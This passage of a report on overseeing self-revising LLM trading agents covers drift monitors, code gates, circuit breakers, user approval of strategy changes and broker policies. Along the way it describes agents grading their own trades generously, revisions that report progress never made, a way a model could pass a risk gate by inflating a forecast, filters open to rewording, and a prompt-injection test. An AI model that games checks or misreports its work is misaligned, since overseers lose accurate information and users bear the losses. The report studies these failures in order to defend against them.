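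An agent's trading can also change because it is responding to the market as designed. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) simulated a stock market in which agents reviewed their returns every ten trading days and could switch trading style. A switch would look like drift to a monitor, even though the model and its instructions had stayed the same. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests looking for changes in how a system behaves given what has happened before. If an agent always halves its positions after a loss, the monitor should treat that reduction as normal and raise an alarm when the positions stay large.

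In the second DX fleet, chosen leverage would be a convenient measure to monitor because it depended little on the market. Its median was 5.0 in both calm and volatile markets, although volatility differed almost sixfold. Barton and colleagues consider this a serious defect, because the agents should have taken less leverage in volatile markets. Chosen leverage did rise by about 0.4 for each step on the user's risk slider, so a sudden move with no change to the slider would deserve investigation. The value of the positions would be a worse measure to monitor, since it tended to rise with volatility.

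Comparing an agent with its peers can also help. If one agent's turnover doubles while a hundred similar agents trade as before, the market is an unlikely cause. But if they all change on the same day, the cause could be the market or a new version of the model they share.

Saved scenarios can separate these causes because they hold the market constant. The developer first runs them with the agent's old memory and settings on the current model. If the pattern of choices has changed, the model or the way the vendor runs it is responsible. If not, the developer swaps in the current memory, and then the current settings, to see which changes the choices. If none of these changes the choices, the market is the most likely explanation. Replay, covered in the next section, applies the same idea to a revision before it takes effect.

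### The records needed to find the cause

These comparisons are possible only if someone has saved, for every decision, the exact model version, the prompt template version, the settings, and the full input, including the memory and market data the model received. A log of trades alone can show, for example, that turnover doubled in June, but not why it doubled.

The DX laboratory matches each decision to the template and settings the agent was using at the time, not to its current ones. Otherwise, an analyst who looked up an agent's template in August could blame it for trades that an earlier version had made in June. The laboratory also plans to attach this information to every order as it goes out.

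The log has to record both what the agent attempted and what happened. In one of the laboratory's tests, 14.9% of tool calls failed even though the software had reported a successful delivery. The laboratory reconstructs profits from completed trades rather than relying on the agents' own reports. *LiveOption* similarly keeps each agent's written reasoning, its intended trades and the trades that went through, so a reviewer can see at which stage something changed.

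Usually, no single party holds all of this. Either the broker's trade records or the user's account statements are enough to calculate the baseline measures and run a CUSUM. The full inputs stay with whoever runs the agent. If a customer has connected their own agent to a broker, those inputs may be stored only on the customer's laptop, or may not be stored at all.

Only the vendor knows for certain whether the weights behind a model's name have changed. A developer can reduce this uncertainty by requesting a fixed, dated version where the vendor offers one, and by running the saved scenarios on a schedule in case the model changes anyway.

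## Checks and limits written in code

A code gate is a fixed program, with no language model in it, that blocks orders or revisions that break a rule. It can act before an agent starts to trade differently, whereas a monitor raises an alarm only afterward. The gate can check every order at any hour, and the agent cannot persuade it to make an exception.

Many trading agents have no coded limits outside the model. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examined 22 systems that can place options orders and found that only 10 enforce such a limit before an order goes out. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) found no stop-loss or position limit outside the model in any of seven academic trading agents with published code. In that paper's simulated market, automatic halts and hard loss limits removed the crashes.

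STEWARD, which traded a $100,000 paper account on live market data in 2026, has the best-documented gate for revisions. Feng and colleagues designed it around four ways in which a self-revising agent can fail without anyone noticing:

- Self-grading: the agent learns from its own opinion of its trades, which tends to be generous.
- Discipline erosion: a revision weakens a rule that limits risk.
- Unauditable change: nobody can trace a revision to the evidence behind it, so nobody can find and undo a bad one.
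- Undetected inertness: a revision passes every check but changes no decision, and the system reports progress it has not made.

They set five requirements to prevent these failures:

1. The system stores every decision with its inputs, in a fixed format that code can read.
2. Code computes all feedback from market outcomes.
3. Each proposed change follows a fixed format and cites the graded record.
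4. Code accepts or rejects each proposal, logs the reason, can undo the change in one step, and cannot alter a protected core.
5. Replay measures what the change does, by running recorded inputs through the old and new versions.

### Rules the agent cannot edit

STEWARD's Portfolio Manager, a language model, never writes an order. It states what share of the account each stock should have, up to 20%, and ordinary code works out how many shares to buy:

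shares = the smaller of (target share × account ÷ price) and (0.005 × account ÷ (price − stop))

The second amount is the number of shares that would lose 0.5% of the account if the price fell to the stop. Suppose the Portfolio Manager requests 8% of a $100,000 account in the stock from the opening example, which is 40 shares at $200 each. With a stop at $170, the code buys only 16 shares (500 ÷ 30, rounded down). With a stop at $150, it buys 10. The planned loss is about $500 either way, so an agent that sets a lower stop gets a smaller position. The formula provides this protection only when the agent buys.

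Some limits depend on numbers that a model supplies. The code skips a trade unless the possible gain is at least 1.2 times the planned loss, but a language model provides the target price used to calculate that gain. An agent could pass the check by forecasting a higher price.

A second program rejects purchases that would overdraw the account's cash, put more than 20% of the account in one stock or 40% in one sector, or take total exposure above 90%. It also rejects any purchase without a stop-loss and all purchases after a 3% loss in a day. Plans that pass go to the Risk Manager, another language model, which can reject or shrink them but cannot restore a purchase that the code has blocked. If the Risk Manager does not respond, the software rejects the plan. During the deployment, the Risk Manager rejected four of 90 plans and made 146 smaller edits.

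The order arithmetic and risk rules are written in code, and the agent can propose changes only to prompts. Each proposal has a field for the agent whose prompt it would change, and that field accepts only six names. These exclude the Risk Manager and the Position Reviewer, which decides whether to sell existing holdings. If a model proposed to relax the Risk Manager's prompt, the software would discard the proposal as invalid without evaluating it. This is much stronger protection than telling a model to leave the risk rules alone, because it works even if the model doesn't follow instructions.

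The protection restrains the agent but not its operators, who can remove rules as easily as they add them. The rule that the account may not trade on borrowed money, for example, took effect on 19 April, 11 days after trading began.

Feng and colleagues also planted false instructions in recorded inputs, such as an order to put 45% of the account in one stock. The Portfolio Manager followed none of them in 30 attempts. The format would have rejected a 45% target anyway, because the maximum is 20%. The test is therefore good evidence about the model, but not about the code behind it, which never had to reject a planted target.

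### Two revisions, from proposal to replay

A language model called the Meta Reflector makes STEWARD's quarterly prompt changes, at most three at a time. It can remove only instructions it added earlier, and it must justify each change with a number from the 90-day trading summary it receives.

A program then checks the form of each proposal. It rejects any that is longer than 300 characters or contains words such as "never", "always" and "override", which could conflict with the risk rules. It also rejects near-copies of existing instructions, judged by how many words the two texts share. These checks are crude, since the program would reject "never ignore a bearish warning" and accept "treat bearish warnings as background noise".

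The program puts accepted instructions in a marked section of the prompt, so it never alters text that people wrote. Each section holds ten instructions, and adding an eleventh removes the oldest, whether or not it was useful. The program saves each quarter's edits together, so the operators can undo them all with one command. Undoing the edits restores the prompts but cannot reverse trades the agent has already made.

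The gate has handled two proposals so far. In the first review, the Meta Reflector attributed 14 of 20 purchases labelled as wrong to the agent buying despite an active bearish warning in the news. It proposed that such warnings should limit the size of a purchase. The gate withheld the proposal because its text was 282 characters long, over the 200-character limit at the time. The operators have since raised that limit to 300, so the same text would now pass.

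Feng and colleagues used replay to test a new instruction that the gate had rejected. They ran recorded mornings through the Portfolio Manager's prompt with and without the instruction. Without it, the model still proposed ten of the purchases later labelled as wrong. With it, the model kept eight of those ten within one percentage point of their original size, reduced one and increased one. Simply rerunning the old prompt changed the size of a typical purchase by 1.8 points, so the instruction had no visible effect. Feng and colleagues conclude that the strict gate did no harm, but this was luck, because the gate had only counted characters.

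The second review, on 30 September, produced the instruction about repeatedly missed opportunities described earlier. The instruction was 185 characters long, and the gate applied it. Feng and colleagues then replayed ten evenings on which it should have mattered and four control evenings on which it should not, twice each. With the new instruction, the evening agent gave its advice in the intended form in five of the 20 relevant replays and none of the eight control replays. Under the old prompt, it did so in none of 20 relevant replays. If all the replays were independent, a difference of five to zero would arise by chance about 5% of the time. Two replays of the same evening are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests.

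The instruction did not improve the content of the advice. The agent's recommendations included 25 of 64 recurring missed stocks with the instruction and 26 without it. The instruction applies when a stock has appeared on at least three evenings, but the agent's input doesn't include that count. The gate could not have detected this fault because nothing was wrong with the text itself, but replay detected it for about $16 in model fees.

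Replay came after the change in this case, so it could not have stopped the change. Feng and colleagues suggest making replay part of the gate. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) describes a system that already does this. It tests each change on recorded sessions and also checks behaviour that was satisfactory before. When replay is unavailable, the system watches a few new sessions to see whether the original fault returns, but this check cannot reveal damage elsewhere.

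A good replay can show that an agent would have bought 10 shares instead of 16, but 14 to 20 recorded days are far too few to tell which decision earns more.

### How the paper account performed

STEWARD's main record covers 102 trading days, from 8 April to 10 September. Neither of the two instructions it wrote for itself was in force during that time, because the gate withheld the first and applied the second three weeks after the period ended. The results are therefore evidence about STEWARD's fixed rules and daily memory, but not about whether it improves by editing its prompts.

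The account returned 5.0%, compared with 12.4% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. On average, only 56% of the account was invested. A mix of 56% index fund and 44% government bills would have returned 7.5%, so low exposure explains much but not all of the gap. The account was less volatile than the index (9.0% a year against 12.4%), but its largest drawdown was deeper (6.0% against 4.5%). Feng and colleagues do not claim investment skill from so short a record.

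The paper emphasises that the account lost only 0.3% between 22 June and 29 July, while a fund of semiconductor stocks fell 24.6%. But the code contributed little to this result, because the agents had already sold their semiconductor stocks in May.

The sales record supports the warning about self-grading. The evening agent labelled 134 of 163 sales as correct. But the positions that the agents chose to close had earned about $800 in total and would have gained another $19,900 if held until the end of the study. Positions closed by automatic stops had earned $3,700 and would have gained only $700 more.

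This does not show that the stops were better at choosing when to sell, because the market rose during the study and the agents closed more than twice as many positions (306 against 132). The comparison reverses over the 20 trading days after a sale, when stocks sold by the stops beat the index by 4.1 percentage points and those sold by the agents beat it by 0.4. Grading by market outcomes keeps the agent's optimism out of the grades, but the grades then depend heavily on luck and on when someone checks the price.

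STEWARD also does not fully meet its own requirement that code compute all feedback. The first proposal relied on a finding that 14 purchases had the same cause, and the second on a count that put 70 of 104 missed opportunities in two categories. Code did the counting, but a language model had assigned the causes and categories. If the model consistently mislabels trades, the Meta Reflector will receive precise figures about a problem that may not exist.

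### Limits in the prompt and limits outside it

A user may think a setting is a limit when the software only passes it to the model as advice. In the first DX fleet, sliders usually overrode users' written strategies, while in the second the text usually overrode the sliders. The April account by Barton and colleagues shows that the software turned the sliders into prompt text and ranked them below high-priority instructions, although they describe the first fleet's sliders as constraints. They report that code enforced other limits, such as the maximum trade size, the permitted tokens, the account balance and the maximum slippage (the gap between the expected price and the actual one), but not the sliders. Whether a slider worked therefore depended on how the model responded to its prompt.

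Small changes in wording could disrupt how the model interpreted the activity settings. Before the launch, the laboratory tried specifying, for each setting, a minimum share of turns on which agents should do nothing. The model treated these minimums as targets, and agents on the highest setting traded on 8.3% of turns, compared with 10.7% for agents on the middle setting. After the laboratory removed the numbers, agents on higher settings traded more often, as intended.

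The laboratory also tried to make agents more careful by having them state their liquidation distance, which is how far the price can move against a position before the exchange closes it. At five times leverage, this is a little under 20%. Agents in the second fleet stated the distance for 45% of new positions but still chose the same sizes. Of the positions with a stated distance, 5.8% ended in liquidation, compared with 1.2% of the rest. Barton and colleagues think agents tended to state the distance when they were planning an aggressive trade, which would explain the difference without the calculation having caused the losses.

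The automatic exit described earlier, a fixed rule outside the model that closes a position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain, would have added 0.39% per position. Most of this improvement would have come from avoiding liquidations, but the rule would also have added 0.17% on average to positions that were never liquidated, with an interval from 0.02% to 0.31%.

Eleven of the 16 exit rules the laboratory tried beat the agents' own exits by a measurable margin, so the exact percentages were not crucial. Moving stops further away in the most volatile quarter of cases worsened results by 0.69% per position. These figures were calculated from mostly simulated trades that filled at the quoted price. In a fast market, a real stop may sell for less.

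A coded limit protects the user only if the order that enforces it reaches the market. In one case, a software fault left 24 of 35 new positions without a protective order. Barton and colleagues recommend opening the position and placing its protective order in a single step, so that the agent cannot hold an unprotected position.

*Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites another team's test in which six models each traded $10,000 on the prediction market Kalshi for 57 days. The models often ignored the risk guidance in their prompts, and only the limits written in code held.

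*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) compared a reminder with a code gate in a simulated market where Claude Sonnet 5.5 was told to keep offering to buy and sell. With neither control, the model traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions, which can make a market look busier than it is. A one-sentence reminder about conduct reduced this to two sessions, and the gate reduced it to none. The gate also cut the model's completed trades by about 15%. Most of the gate's 89 rejections came from a separate rule about how many price levels the model could use, and only 16 were for attempted self-trades. A badly chosen rule can therefore reduce a user's trading more than the rule that prevents self-trading.

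The gate rejects exactly the orders that the alarm looks for, so the alarm cannot go off while the gate is working. The finding of zero violations therefore shows only that the gate works as designed, and the agent may still break rules that nobody has coded.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker halts trading or withdraws the agent's autonomy when losses pass a set level. STEWARD's breaker cancels pending purchases and sells everything after a 3% loss in a day. Wang and colleagues' agent stops opening positions after a set drawdown. AllPath's breaker restricts learning rather than trading. If the account falls too far below its highest value, revisions that would have taken effect automatically must wait for the user's approval. Zhang made this requirement last until a person resets it.

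The software can withdraw AllPath's autonomy at any time, but only a person can restore it. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) proposes the same rule for agents in general. The rule makes sense because withdrawing autonomy by mistake only causes delay, while restoring it by mistake can lose money.

There is almost no evidence from live trading on how well these breakers work. AllPath's breaker never tripped, and STEWARD's never had to sell. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) found that papers often mention such mechanisms but seldom describe them in enough detail for others to reproduce them.

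The best evidence comes from a backtest of STEWARD's rules on 80 stocks from 2015 to 2026, with no language model involved. When a program picked stocks at random, the rules reduced the typical maximum drawdown from 37% to 28% and the annual return from 17% to 14%. When the program bought recent winners, the rules reduced the drawdown from 61% to 33%. Without the breaker, the drawdown would have been 60%, and stops alone left it at 61%. Because the list of stocks dates from 2026, it favours companies that did well, so Feng and colleagues rely only on comparisons between versions. This breaker bought back in the next morning, so the result doesn't apply to a breaker that waits for a person.

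The threshold is difficult to set. If a strategy has 15% annual volatility, makes nothing on average and never changes, its account will fall at least 10% below its peak in roughly nine years out of ten. A 20% threshold would trip in about one year in four. A breaker with a low threshold therefore trips mostly because of bad luck, while one with a high threshold allows a large loss first. Neither would respond to the stop's move from $170 to $150 until the account had lost money.

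*Assured autonomy* (2025) describes a way to withdraw an agent's autonomy in stages. A first breach tightens the agent's limits, repeated breaches switch it to a conservative strategy, and prolonged high risk requires a person to authorise each action. False alarms do less harm under this scheme because the first response is mild.

A breaker can also respond to something other than a loss. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a trading agent's model is replaced by a less thoroughly tested one. The agent can still analyse stocks and make recommendations, but it loses permission to place orders. This would catch a risky change before any loss, if the software can detect that the model has changed.

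### A well-formed change can still be unwise

Suppose the Meta Reflector proposes this instruction for the Portfolio Manager: "When a semiconductor stock dips after a rally, buy the largest position allowed." STEWARD's gate will accept it if the justification cites a recent win rate, because the instruction is short, names an agent that the system may edit and contains no forbidden word. The other rules would limit any losses, since the account could hold no more than 40% in one sector. But no rule in the gate checks whether buying semiconductor stocks after a dip is a good idea.

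In some fields, a gate can block any change that hasn't been shown to work. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes a coding agent that may change itself only if the change passes a statistical test with a fixed allowance for error. A coding agent can run its program and see within minutes whether a fault is gone, but a trading agent would need years to gather comparable evidence about profit. A gate that required such evidence would therefore block nearly every revision, including good ones.

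Code can enforce only the parts of a mandate that someone has turned into numbers, such as "no more than 20% in one stock". If a client asks for "nothing too risky, because I need the money for a house next year", a person must decide what that means for position sizes and stop-loss levels before a program can check it.

AllPath's code gates mainly check that a revision is consistent and leaves the agent's permissions unchanged. They rejected none of the 56 automatic revisions, which added 19 well-formed trading rules. Zhang later removed 11 of these rules, typically eight days after the agent had added them. Zhang points out that a removal doesn't prove a rule was wrong, since a user may reorganise a strategy for other reasons. But each of the 11 rules could trade until a person reviewed and removed it.

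## Requiring the user's approval before a change takes effect

Change approval would have required the user to accept each of those 11 rules before it took effect. AllPath ran first with this requirement and then without it. Zhang, who built the system and is its only user, knows of no earlier published account of a live trading agent that worked both ways.

### One revision from start to finish

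AllPath's public code comes with sample data, including a revision to a strategy for Nvidia shares. The strategy sells if the price falls below $140, and the agent wants to raise that stop to $150. A real revision takes the same path:

1. During its nightly review, the agent writes a new version of the strategy file and gives a reason for the change. It can look up prices, holdings and past trades, by default in at most 12 rounds. It has no tool for placing an order, editing the file directly or approving its own proposal.
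2. Code checks that the proposal is readable, belongs to an existing strategy, has a higher version number than the current file, and changes only the thesis and the rules.
3. The proposal joins a queue, along with a snapshot of the file the agent started from (the base file).
4. When the user opens the proposal, AllPath compares it with the current file. The screen shows version 3 becoming version 4 and the stop moving from $140 to $150, and hides five unchanged lines. It also shows the agent's reason: $140 is now 23% below the market price, and a stop at $150 would limit the fall to about 18%.
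5. The user approves the revision or rejects it, with or without a reason.
6. After an approval, code repeats its checks against the strategy file as it now stands. That file must match the base file byte for byte. If it doesn't, the revision returns to the queue and the strategy stays as it was.
7. Code writes the new version to the strategy file and adds a copy to a permanent history.

AllPath makes the comparison again each time because the file can change while a proposal waits. Suppose the agent makes two proposals from a file with a stop at $170. The first raises the stop to $180. The second adds a rule to take profits at $260 and copies everything else, including the old stop. If the user approved both and the software saved each file in turn, the second approval would put the stop back to $170. A comparison stored on the night of the proposal would show only the new profit rule, but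 a fresh one also shows the stop falling from $180 to $170 and warns that the file has changed. The byte-for-byte check then blocks the revision.

In an early version of AllPath, approving a leftover proposal would have silently undone a tighter stop. An independent reviewer found the fault before the code went live.

Old approval links cause a similar problem. AllPath can send the user a notification with a link that approves a proposal. Each link works once and expires after 24 hours. If the user's chat with the agent produces a newer draft for the same strategy, AllPath withdraws the older draft and cancels its link. AllPath withdrew three drafts this way on 8 September.

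### What the agent may not edit

A strategy file also contains an authorisation level and a status, and the agent can change neither. When a rule's condition is met, the authorisation level determines whether AllPath only notifies the user, asks the user to confirm the order, or places the order itself within fixed risk limits. The status determines whether the program that watches prices reads the strategy.

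Only a person can change the authorisation and status fields. If the agent could edit the authorisation, a single revision could let every later order go through without the user's approval, and the user might miss that line among a dozen others. If it could edit the status, it could disable a stop without changing the stop's price. STEWARD's gate similarly prevents the agent from changing the prompts that control risk.

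This protection has a gap, because a new rule can trade on its own if the user has already allowed its strategy to do so. AllPath's options rules always work this way. On 31 August, after nightly revisions had stopped needing approval, the agent added an options exit rule to four strategies. Neither the rule nor any order it triggered needed a person's approval.

The agent can also write to its memory without approval, although code screens each entry for planted instructions. One lesson it recorded was about the delay from asking the user to confirm orders, which took roughly 20 to 120 minutes. On 21 September, a sale of Micron shares meant for a price above $1,050 went through at $1,038. The agent concluded that it should treat each trigger as a zone of about 1% either side of the written price, and that a trade inside the zone doesn't show a fault in the rule. Code still enforces the written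 price, but this unapproved lesson changes how the agent judges its rules in later reviews.

### Six proposals that needed approval

Between 11 and 27 August, the nightly review produced six proposals. Zhang approved four and refused two. The first corrected a mistake in units. In the Nvidia strategy, the target holding was a fraction of the account, so 0.2 meant 20%, but the rules for adding to the position used percentages. A cap of 12% therefore appeared as 12, which the program read as 1,200%. The account could never reach that level, so the cap had no effect. The agent noticed this while auditing the newly written file and proposed caps of 0.16 and 0.2.

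The revision also deleted a rule for buying when the price was rising. The agent argued that such a purchase that day had raised the average cost of the shares by 2.4%, while the purchases planned for lower prices had become unreachable. This was a judgement about the market based on one trade. AllPath's screen lets the user approve or reject a revision only as a whole, so a user who wanted just the correction would have had to reject the revision and ask for another.

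The correction also deserved review. A pure change of units turns 12% into 0.12, but Zhang reports new caps of 0.16 and 0.2. The agent may therefore have raised a limit while repairing it, although Zhang does not list every old cap. Such changes would be easier to review if the agent had to put repairs and strategy changes in separate revisions.

Both refusals concerned chip stocks that had risen too far for the strategies to buy, since they bought only after a fall in price. The agent proposed buying closer to the market price: TSMC at about $440, and Nvidia below $215 with higher caps on the position. It argued that this meant buying as the price tested a support level, not chasing a rally. Both proposals passed the checks done in code. Zhang refused them, believing that the chip industry is cyclical and that it was better to wait for prices to come back down.

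The refusals show that a user can contribute a view of the market that the agent doesn't have. Zhang does not report the account's returns, and the refusals alone don't show that the view was right. Zhang wrote down the reasons on 12 September, more than two weeks after the later refusal, so they may be tidier than the thinking at the time. With only six decisions, two of them refusals, the long-run refusal rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 78%.

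The median wait for a decision was 8.8 hours, and waits ranged from 11 minutes to 80.7 hours. The old rules stay in force during the wait. The US stock market closes for 17.5 hours on a weeknight, so a revision that the agent proposes soon after the close and the user approves 8.8 hours later loses no trading time. The longest wait spanned a weekend and must have included at least one full trading day. Such a delay rarely matters for a change to the reasons for holding a stock. It matters more for a repair like the one to the position caps, because the account has no working limit until the user responds.

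### Five weeks of automatic changes

On the evening of 27 August, Zhang changed one setting, and until 2 October nightly revisions took effect within minutes, without approval. The agent made 56 revisions to 20 strategies in that period, and the gates rejected none. Of these, 32 were for the paper account and 24 were for a "shadow" account, which mirrors Zhang's real holdings but cannot send orders. In the paper account, revisions rose from about 2.5 a week to about six. The market was also moving, so the increase doesn't show that the agent revised strategies more readily without supervision.

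Zhang later removed 11 of the 19 rules the agent had added, between one and 17 days after they took effect. Four of the 11 were copies of the options exit rule, which the agent added on 31 August and Zhang removed from all four strategies on 8 September. The removals therefore represent at most eight separate decisions, and the median lag of eight days depends heavily on that one case. A later nightly review deleted two more rules, leaving six of the 19.

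The agent also made 67 edits to the conditions in existing rules, and Zhang never restored an edited condition to its earlier value. The edits may have been sound, but a changed number in an old rule is also harder to notice than a whole new rule, and the record doesn't show which of these explains the lack of reversals.

Zhang interprets the removals as oversight that was delayed rather than lost. That fairly describes what this user did, but reviewing a rule afterwards protects the account less than approving it beforehand, because removing the rule doesn't reverse its trades. Later review also depends on the user continuing to read the files when nothing requires it. The public journal of the paper account shows how closely Zhang followed the system, and most retail customers would probably follow it less closely.

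The 57 revisions that came out of Zhang's chats with the agent still needed approval throughout these five weeks. Zhang approved 53 and refused one, and newer drafts replaced the other three before Zhang decided on them. The approval rate was much higher than the four in six for nightly proposals, but the two groups are hard to compare. Zhang had used the chats to remove the agent's rules, so some of the approvals only confirmed Zhang's own requests. A user who was tired of being asked could also approve proposals at this rate.

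The two periods came one after the other, in different markets, so AllPath cannot show which arrangement is safer, and Zhang doesn't claim that it does. The user whose judgement the study examines is also its first author. The agent traded on paper, without real money, and a user with money at stake might check more carefully or overrule the agent out of anxiety. The removal of a rule doesn't prove that it was bad. Outsiders can't check the counts against the log, which is private. They can check the paper account's daily journal, but it begins on 31 August, after the approval period ended.

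### What the user needs to see

For several days, none of AllPath's four live strategies had a working stop-loss, because their status was "draft" and the program that watches prices reads only "active" strategies. Every page still displayed them as normal. If Zhang had approved a tighter stop during those days, it would not have worked either. No code check caught the problem, and Zhang found it by hand. AllPath now puts a "not monitored" badge on such strategies wherever they appear. It also displays the time of the program's last check, so that users can tell whether the market is quiet or the program has stopped.

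Wrong labels can mislead a user just as badly. AllPath once sent an order at 16:27 on a Monday, after the market had closed, and displayed that as the time of purchase. The order didn't go through until 9:34 on Tuesday, so for 17 hours Zhang wrongly believed the account held the purchase. The pages now list the order time and the purchase time separately.

Users also need current figures when they approve an order. In AllPath's sample data, a rule to buy $2,000 of AMD shares below $155 triggers at $154.62. By the time the user opens the request, the price has risen 6.2% to $164.15, above the rule's limit. The screen shows both prices, the difference, the approximate number of shares (12.18) and whether the market is open. A user who saw only "buy $2,000 of AMD" might approve a purchase that no longer met the rule's condition.

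The screen for a revision shows fewer facts of this kind. In the Nvidia sample, the only estimate of how far the position could fall comes from the agent's own argument for the change. If the agent in the opening example proposed its lower stop, the user would see $170 become $150 but would have to work out the change in the planned loss. Code could calculate that change from the number of shares and the two prices, which it already has. It could also show the result next to the limit in the user's mandate and list any decisions that changed in replay. Otherwise, the user approves a change in wording without knowing its effect on the account.

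### What brokers offered in 2026

Brokers' own pages describe approval of trades, and they differ mainly in whether the broker's software or the customer's agent asks for it. The clearest separation between agent and customer is in Interactive Brokers' *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools*, where the agent only drafts orders and the customer submits them, so an agent that failed to ask for approval could not trade.

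The Munich-based bank Scalable Capital (2026) opened its platform to AI assistants on 25 August. Customers approve trades and savings plans before execution and must also explicitly confirm each trade's cost information. It is less clear whether they can switch approval off. In *MCP & CLI for AI agents*, Scalable Capital promises order approval but also offers "read only", "restricted" and "full access" permission levels without defining them. On the same page, it promotes a command-line tool for scripts and automated workflows, where approving each order would be most inconvenient.

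Bitpanda (2026), an Austrian platform for crypto, shares and metals, accepts authorisation either for an individual order or in advance for later orders. It seems stricter on its help page, where it promises that the assistant trades only when the customer confirms. But Bitpanda's developer documentation, *MCP Server*, warns that an agent can trade once it has an access key with trading permission. In July, Bitpanda (2026) launched automated trading on Fusion, its platform for active traders, and advertised strategies that run around the clock without the user touching the interface.

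A customer can set daily limits on purchases and sales for a Bitpanda access key, for example €100 each, and Bitpanda's server enforces them whether or not the agent cooperates. Nobody can change or remove the limits for that key once they are set, so the agent cannot raise them, just as AllPath's agent cannot raise its own authorisation. The limits are optional, though, and the agent can set them itself if the customer hasn't. They also cap only the amount traded, so an agent could replace a cautious strategy with a reckless one and stay within them.

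Robinhood relies on the customer's agent to ask for approval before trading. Its *Agentic Trading overview* says that customers can review what the agent is about to do, but that an agent told not to ask can trade without confirmation. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists one tool that simulates an order and returns warnings and another that places the order, but the list doesn't require the agent to use the first before the second. At the May launch, Robinhood gave customers firmer control over an agent's credit card purchases than over its trades. Customers could require manual approval for every card purchase, but for trades Robinhood promised only previews "when appropriate".

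Robinhood may introduce a stronger control. Its *AI Agent Agreement* covers employees who test the company's own agent, which is not yet available to the public. The test accounts have a "Trade Approvals" setting that determines whether the agent must ask for confirmation before each trade. The setting was still under construction, and Robinhood warned testers not to rely on it. Testers can also have the agent create automations that run as often as every minute, or up to 390 times in a regular US trading day. Turning approvals back on stops new trades from going through unconfirmed, but does not cancel orders already sent.

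In its instruction file for agents, eToro tells them to present planned trades and ask for confirmation before opening or closing a position, unless the user explicitly asks for another arrangement. This default is an instruction to a language model, so it is weaker than a check in eToro's own software. Approval is also not compulsory. eToro's *For the First Time, You Can Let Your AI Agent Trade* describes a customer's strategy that runs autonomously with $1,000, moving into defensive holdings when the VIX, an index of expected share-price volatility, rises above 25 and buying shares again when it drops below 20.

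| Broker | Trade approval | Can the user do without it? | Change approval required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive Brokers | In the broker's own platform | No | No |
| Scalable Capital | Before each trade or savings plan | Unclear at "full access" | No |
| Bitpanda | For each order or in advance | Yes, by consenting in advance | No |
| Robinhood, customers' own agents | When the agent asks | Yes, by telling the agent not to ask | No |
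| Robinhood, own agent in employee tests | A setting, still under construction | Yes, by switching it off | No |
| eToro | The agent's default instruction | Yes, by asking the agent | No |

None of these brokers says that users must approve changes of strategy, though the workflows that Public's agent proposes come closer to such a requirement. Requiring approval would be hard with a connected agent, because the strategy is stored on the customer's computer or with the AI company and the broker has no file to check for changes. Scalable Capital tells customers that it doesn't review or monitor their agents, and Robinhood tells its customers much the same.

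A broker that runs its own agent has less excuse for not asking users to approve changes. Robinhood stores its test agent's memory on its own systems and acknowledges that the memory influences the agent's later actions. Testers can ask the agent to display and correct the memory, but they have to think to ask. Robinhood could instead show them each new entry before the agent uses it.

Permission to trade can also outlast the strategy the user gave it for. eToro's *Intelligence for Everyone* promises that the agent "executes within your rules", but the broker's record of those rules can contain very little detail. In the example from eToro's *AI-managed portfolios with token delegation*, an agent's portfolio has a name ("momentum-strategy-v1"), a one-line description and a revocable list of permissions. If the agent switched from buying rising shares to buying falling ones, all three would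 stay the same. Likewise, if the agent in the VIX example raised its threshold from 25 to 35, eToro would receive no order at 25 and have no reason to ask the customer about the change.

### Approving every trade while the strategy changes

Suppose the user in the opening example has to approve every order, and the agent buys the 40 shares in four lots of ten, each at $200. After the second purchase, the agent lowers its stop.

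| Event | Request to the user | Shares held | Stop | Planned loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First purchase | Buy 10 shares at $200 | 10 | $170 | $300 |
| Second purchase | Buy 10 shares at $200 | 20 | $170 | $600 |
| Agent lowers the stop | None | 20 | $150 | $1,000 |
| Third purchase | Buy 10 shares at $200 | 30 | $150 | $1,500 |
| Fourth purchase | Buy 10 shares at $200 | 40 | $150 | $2,000 |

The user approves four identical orders and can expect a planned loss of $1,200, but the planned loss is actually $2,000. None of the orders shows the stop, so reading them more carefully would not have helped.

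AllPath's user, Zhang, was in a similar position in September, confirming orders while nightly revisions took effect without approval. Zhang approved 11 of 12 stock orders over the whole study. AllPath's order screen identifies the rule behind each request, so Zhang could check whether the agent had rewritten it. A broker's order screen doesn't identify the rule when the rules are in a customer's own agent.

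A user can require approval for changes to an agent's strategy without requiring it for each trade, and this arrangement is better for a stop-loss. The user agrees once to a sale at $170, and code carries it out if the price falls to that level. If the sale itself needed confirmation, the price could fall much further during a delay of 20 to 120 minutes, and a user who was asleep might not respond until the next day. This is one reason AllPath executes some stops without asking, though its user could still insist on approving any change to their trigger price.

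In the third row of the table above, the user would have received a request under change approval, provided the agent had to write its new stop as a revision. If the agent had instead saved a lesson that led a language model to hold the shares below $170, the user would not have received a request under either kind of approval.

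## When asking the user helps, and what can replace asking every time

Asking a user to approve a change protects them only if their answer improves on the agent's own choice by enough to justify the time and delay. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this condition with a simple model. A robot is considering an action but doesn't know how much it is worth to a person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and let the person stop it. Its only aim is to do what is best for the person, so it should ask whenever asking has the highest expected value.

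### What a veto is worth

Suppose a revision has a 60% chance of gaining the user $300 and a 40% chance of losing $400. Applying it without asking is worth

0.6 × 300 − 0.4 × 400 = $20

and dropping it is worth nothing. If the user judges any change correctly with probability q, good changes go through with probability q and bad ones with probability 1 − q. Asking is then worth

0.6 × q × 300 − 0.4 × (1 − q) × 400 = 340q − 160

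Asking is worth more than the $20 expected from acting without asking when q, the probability that the user judges a change correctly, is above 0.53. If each request costs the user $50 in time and delay, q has to be above 0.68. With a perfect judge, asking is worth $180 before that cost. This is $160 more than acting without asking, because the user prevents the whole expected loss from bad changes (0.4 × $400).

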